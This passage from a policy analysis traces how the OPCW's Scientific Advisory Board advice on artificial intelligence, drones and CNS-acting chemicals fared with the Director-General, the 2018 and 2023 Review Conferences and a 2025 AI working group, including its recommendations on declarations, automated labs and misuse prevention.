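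The board relied mostly on ethical guidelines to prevent misuse. It encouraged States Parties to promote codes of conduct among their scientists and noted that companies were adopting ethical frameworks for AI. The Collaborations Pharmaceuticals team said it had never thought about misuse, and such guidelines can help well-meaning researchers in that position. They do little to stop someone who intends harm, and the report gives no evidence of how well companies followed their frameworks.

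### No mention of large language models

The 2023 report does not discuss large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The closest it comes is a remark in paragraph 25 of the annex that chemistry could benefit from advances in "natural language processing".

Timing explains most of this. The board finalised its text in September 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and the report came out almost three months later. But language models were not new in 2022, and the board's job was to look ahead. Few of the chemists it consulted seem to have thought language models were relevant to chemistry. None of the Hague talks that Saeed and colleagues summarised in August 2023 was about them.

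The omission matters because language models change who can use the technology. The programs in the 2023 report were specialised, and users needed to know enough chemistry to judge the output, whereas a chatbot explains things in ordinary language to anyone who asks. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* describes language models that can answer graduate-level science questions and, when built into agents, automate harder tasks. It also treats machine learning as accelerating the dual-use risks of chemistry.

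The two main risks the board identified in 2023 were new chemicals and new synthesis routes. Help with using existing knowledge is a different risk, and the single sentence in the 2018 annex about access to production procedures comes closer to describing it. The board observed in paragraph 8 of the 2023 report that innovation was putting scientific tools within reach of new actors, but it did not apply this point to AI in its recommendations.

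Later slides from the OPCW list more potential risks, including fast access to information, lower technical barriers and misinformation. They still quote the board's 2023 recommendation to monitor AI closely. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), a temporary working group on AI first met officially in April 2025, two and a half years after the board finalised its report.

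## What the Director-General and the States Parties did with the advice

Ahmet Üzümcü wrote the Director-General's response to the 2018 report in June 2018, shortly before his term ended. His successor, Fernando Arias, wrote the February 2023 response. Both accepted the board's advice on AI. The Review Conferences that followed ended without agreement, for reasons that had little to do with science.

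### Two responses

In paragraph 10 of OPCW's *Response by the Director-General to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2018), Üzümcü discussed AI as one of several tools for analysing data. He expected these tools to keep getting more powerful and wanted the Secretariat to monitor them closely. He thought anyone hoping to benefit from them would have to work with the developers, so that the tools suited their users. The paragraph does not mention the board's warning that AI had dual-use potential. Üzümcü told governments that discussions of science had to "move beyond speculation about the next potential challenge", which was close to the board's view.

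The Director-General was firmer than the board about staffing, writing in paragraph 28 that the Secretariat must have staff trained to develop and support its data tools. He also asked the Secretariat's units to propose ways to carry out the board's recommendations. On drones, he called monitoring "of the utmost importance" and invited the States Parties to share their views on the risks.

The Director-General was more reserved about the meaning of "produced by synthesis". He noted that the board had given the same advice several times and the Industry Cluster had discussed it at length, but countries still declared their plants in different ways. Some had not answered the Secretariat's 2016 survey on biological production. He also doubted that the Secretariat could judge whether a type of biological plant was convertible without considering each plant's purpose, capacity and products. He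 left the question to governments, which had already failed to settle it, by suggesting that the Review Conference take it up in a wider review of industry inspections. That review would also cover older recommendations that nobody had carried out, such as exempting some plants from declaration.

Arias wrote much more about AI five years later, in his 2023 response. In paragraph 12 he called its spread "particularly striking" and listed possible benefits, including stronger verification, safer work using robots, and faster research on medical treatments. In paragraph 13 he shared the board's concern that AI could speed up the discovery of toxic chemicals and ways to make them. He asked the board to monitor AI "with renewed interest" and to identify specific opportunities for the Secretariat. The board had just recommended that the OPCW monitor AI closely, so he was assigning part of that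 work to the board itself. But his request for specific opportunities was useful, because the board's advice on how inspectors could use AI had become vague.

Arias agreed that drones and biotechnology needed further monitoring. In his paragraphs on biotechnology, he did not take up the annex's call for discussions on international governance. He considered chemical production technologies a priority that deserved a detailed study.

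### The 2018 conference

The board's chair presented its report to the Fourth Review Conference on 26 November 2018. *Remarks by Dr Christopher Timperley, Chair of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* (Timperley 2018) goes through the recommendations by theme, from biological production and the schedules to satellite images and drones. It does not mention AI, although the board had advice on the subject.

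Richard Guthrie, an independent observer, followed both conferences in daily reports. In the CWC Review Conference Report's *The Conference of States Parties & the Review Conference* (2018), he counted about 18 hours of general debate. Delegations recognised, as they had at earlier conferences, that the Convention must keep up with science. Many supported turning the OPCW's laboratory into a larger Centre for Chemistry and Technology, and Belgium, France and South Korea were among those that promised money.

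Iran was less enthusiastic about the board's report. In its statement on the report, Iran took note of it and recalled that Article VIII makes the Conference of the States Parties responsible for reviewing scientific developments (Islamic Republic of Iran, 2018). In a separate statement on economic and technological development, it stressed how much peaceful uses of chemistry can improve people's lives and asked for thorough consideration of how scientific advances affect the Convention (Islamic Republic of Iran, 2018). Iran's working paper *The OPCW and Science and Technology* (2018) emphasized Article XI, which covers international cooperation in peaceful chemistry. According to Guthrie, Iran also argued that countries applied controls on chemical transfers unfairly. The Non-Aligned Movement and China welcomed recent OPCW workshops on carrying out Article XI. For these countries, the review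 of science was partly about access to technology.

The use of chemical weapons in Syria divided the conference. In June 2018 the States Parties had voted, by 82 to 24 with 26 abstentions, to have the Secretariat help identify who was behind chemical attacks. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the most vocal supporters. China, Iran, Russia and Syria, among the most vocal opponents, argued that the decision went beyond the Convention and politicised the OPCW. The dispute continued in votes on the budget just before the Review Conference opened.

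On the evening of 29 November, delegates discussed a compromise text by the conference's chair, Agustín Vásquez Gómez of El Salvador, and many of them liked it. The United States objected that the text named Islamic State as a user of chemical weapons but not Syria, although the same investigators had found both responsible. Syria replied that the UN Security Council had not endorsed those findings. Delegates also argued at length over whether to "welcome" new members, including the State of Palestine. The talks failed that night, and the next day Vásquez Gómez issued the text on his own authority.

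This document has two versions, which differ in a way that matters for the board's advice. In the first, OPCW's *Chairperson's Report of the Proceedings of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), the chairperson listed 18 paragraphs or subparagraphs on which delegations could not agree. He did not list paragraph 9.23, which notes the board's report and the Director-General's response and includes a request that the Director-General and the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, take the recommendations into account. He also did not list the paragraphs on adapting verification to scientific change, keeping the schedules up to date and following the convergence of chemistry and biology. None of these paragraphs mentions AI.

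Several delegations then objected to the list. They had negotiated on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, so in their view no paragraph could count as accepted. Vásquez Gómez removed the list from the revised version (RC-4/3/Rev.1) and stated the principle instead. The first version is good evidence that the science paragraphs were not in serious dispute, but the conference never adopted them.

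### The 2023 conference

The Fifth Review Conference, held from 15 to 19 May 2023, was the shortest so far. The board's chair presented its 45 recommendations on the third morning. In the CWC Review Conference Report's *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023), Guthrie listed eight themes from about seven and a half hours of general debate, including Syria, staffing, money and the admission of non-governmental organisations. Neither AI nor the board's report was among them. Guthrie warned that his list was not comprehensive and that he had looked for subjects likely to cause arguments. Some delegations may well have spoken about AI, but not as a point they were preparing to fight over.

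Negotiators made progress on several practical subjects, including industry verification and relations with outside experts. The wording on Syria was again the hardest to agree on, and on Thursday afternoon the chair of the drafting committee reported that consensus was impossible. Many delegates were surprised that the talks had stopped a day early. Guthrie thought stopping then may have kept positions from hardening.

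This time there was no chairperson's text on the substance. The conference adopted a factual account of its proceedings, which records in paragraph 12.2 that there was no consensus on a final document. The board's 2023 advice therefore received even less political backing than its 2018 advice, although governments had more reason to discuss AI by then.

A failed Review Conference does limited damage. Guthrie pointed out in 2018 that the OPCW makes its key decisions, including the budget, at the yearly Conference of the States Parties, and that its daily work could continue without a final document. The OPCW lost political direction, but the Director-General could still act on advice within his own powers, which included much of the advice on AI.

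### What happened to the advice on AI

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | The board recommends that it and the Secretariat keep assessing AI |
| June 2022 | The board and IUPAC hold a workshop on AI in chemistry |
| February 2023 | The board recommends close monitoring, and Arias asks it for renewed attention to AI |
| April 2024 | Arias meets ten outside experts on AI in The Hague |
| July 2024 | Arias tells the Executive Council that he will set up a working group on AI |
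| October 2024 | Morocco and the OPCW hold a global conference on AI in Rabat |
| January to December 2025 | The working group carries out its one-year mandate |
| March 2026 | The working group's report comes out |

None of these steps needed the agreement of a Review Conference. More than four years passed between the first recommendation and a workshop devoted to AI, and less than three between Arias's 2023 response and the end of the working group's mandate. The pandemic probably caused part of the early delay. Interest in AI had also grown widely by 2024, so the board's advice does not fully explain the later speed.

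The Rabat conference, held from 22 to 24 October 2024, brought the subject directly to governments. According to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the working group's report, 190 people attended from governments, industry, universities and other organisations. They represented 46 States Parties, about a quarter of the membership, and came from all five OPCW regional groups. According to the report, the discussions met their objectives "in full", but this is the organiser's own assessment.

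The working group had 15 members from 14 States Parties. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the SAB chaired it, with Hajar Mousannif as vice-chair. It met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, held online meetings every two weeks for most of the year, and heard 26 presentations. The European Union and the United States paid for its work and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so governments that could not agree on a final document in 2018 or 2023 were evidently willing to support technical work on AI.

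### What the working group found

The group's main concern was expertise. It noted that in the past, anyone trying to make a chemical weapon illicitly needed practical knowledge that comes only from experience, as well as ingredients, equipment and suppliers. AI tools can now help with the planning, which reduces the time and skill that part takes. This weakens one of the reasons Forman and Kelle gave in 2022 for thinking that a molecule alone is not enough to make a weapon. The other obstacles remain, so the finding does not mean that AI can give someone a weapon.

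The group paid special attention to two kinds of automated laboratory. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. The group cited the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, which had counted 15 organisations offering such services. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment from the results of the last one. The 2023 report had covered robots that make chemicals, but the working group said more about who can use such equipment and from where. If the person who designs an experiment never handles a chemical, some of the traditional signs of a weapons programme may be missing. Most of these laboratories still serve advanced research, and the group expected them to spread.

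The group also named large language models among the tools that people could misuse, which the board had not done in 2023. It considered accidents as well as hostile use, since a user may lack experience or trust an automated answer too much.

Its 16 recommendations are more concrete than anything the board had proposed on AI. The most practical ones would have the Secretariat:

- build a system that turns old and new declarations into searchable data, with an expert checking and approving each record
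- hire data scientists and software engineers
- set up a secure chatbot, cut off from outside networks, that could give inspectors technical information and help with office work
- train inspectors with simulated sites and incidents
- test AI models that identify chemicals from instrument readings, including readings from sensors on drones

Some of this was not new. In 2018 the board had asked for searchable inspection reports, and Üzümcü had written that the Secretariat was already developing tools to analyse declarations and needed trained staff to support them. Eight years later, the working group was still asking for machine-readable declarations and for people with AI skills. The Secretariat may have made progress in between, but evidently not enough for the group to consider either job done.

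Hiring may be difficult. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, and Guthrie reported in 2023 that this had made it hard to keep certain skills. Several governments also want international organisations to work without budget increases. The recommendations include no costs or deadlines, and the yearly conference controls the budget, so the States Parties could slow this part of the plan without rejecting it.

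To prevent misuse, the group recommended that the Secretariat list the companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and make them aware of the risks, starting with those whose tools anyone can use without an identity check. It also wanted a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries on these platforms. In 2018, Üzümcü had advised working with developers to get better tools, and the group added the aim of preventing harm.

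This goes further than the board's earlier reliance on codes of conduct, but it depends on companies that the OPCW does not regulate. A company can look for suspicious queries on its own servers, but not when someone runs open-source software on a private computer, and the group noted that such software exists. The group acknowledged in paragraph 47 that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggested that the organisation could contribute to certification standards and join wider discussions of AI rules.

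The group also recommended that the Secretariat explore using AI to study chemicals related to known warfare agents, and possible new ways of making them, to prepare for future threats. This would address the board's 2023 concern with speed, but the results would also be useful to an attacker, so the Secretariat would have to protect them carefully.

The last two recommendations are for training in the States Parties and for partnerships between countries with advanced AI and countries that are starting out. These fit the concerns about access and cooperation that Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement raised in 2018, and may make the package easier for more governments to support. Both depend on governments taking part, which the Secretariat cannot arrange alone.

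### Chemicals that act on the central nervous system

The advice on AI met little open opposition, partly because no government had to give anything up to follow it. Some governments did have something to give up under the board's advice on chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Such chemicals can sedate people or make them unconscious, and too high a dose can kill. The Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, and some governments had explored spraying these chemicals for that purpose.

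In 2018 Timperley told delegates that the technical discussion was "exhausted" and that there was "no value in revisiting the science as the facts and dangers remain unchanged". The board wanted the Secretariat to prepare to investigate the use of these chemicals. Üzümcü supported developing methods to analyse them and encouraged governments to read the board's advice before the conference.

The remaining question was what counts as law enforcement, and scientists could not answer it for governments. Australia and Switzerland led a group of more than 40 countries that wanted the States Parties to discuss it. New Zealand, one of the group, said it would use only chemicals that met the Convention's definition of riot control agents. OPCW's *Twenty-Third Session of the Conference of States Parties* lists a paper Russia submitted on the subject. The United States accused Iran of pursuing such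 chemicals for offensive purposes, and Iran rejected the American allegations as baseless.

Vásquez Gómez proposed a mild sentence saying that these chemicals "should be a matter of consideration among States Parties", but it was one of the 18 items on his list of paragraphs without consensus. Delegations did not object to a request to consider all the board's recommendations, but they could not agree to discuss this one.

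The States Parties settled the main point at their yearly conference in December 2021, more than three years after the board's 2018 report. They adopted the understanding that spraying these chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement as a purpose the Convention allows. The advice on AI had produced no such decision by governments about what they may do. The board's work had helped to resolve the technical questions, but getting a decision also required a group of countries to keep raising the matter.

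The States Parties also asked the board to keep reviewing the science it had called exhausted. In 2023 Arias agreed with the board that it should stay vigilant, because the pharmaceutical industry was changing quickly and AI could add to the effect of those changes.
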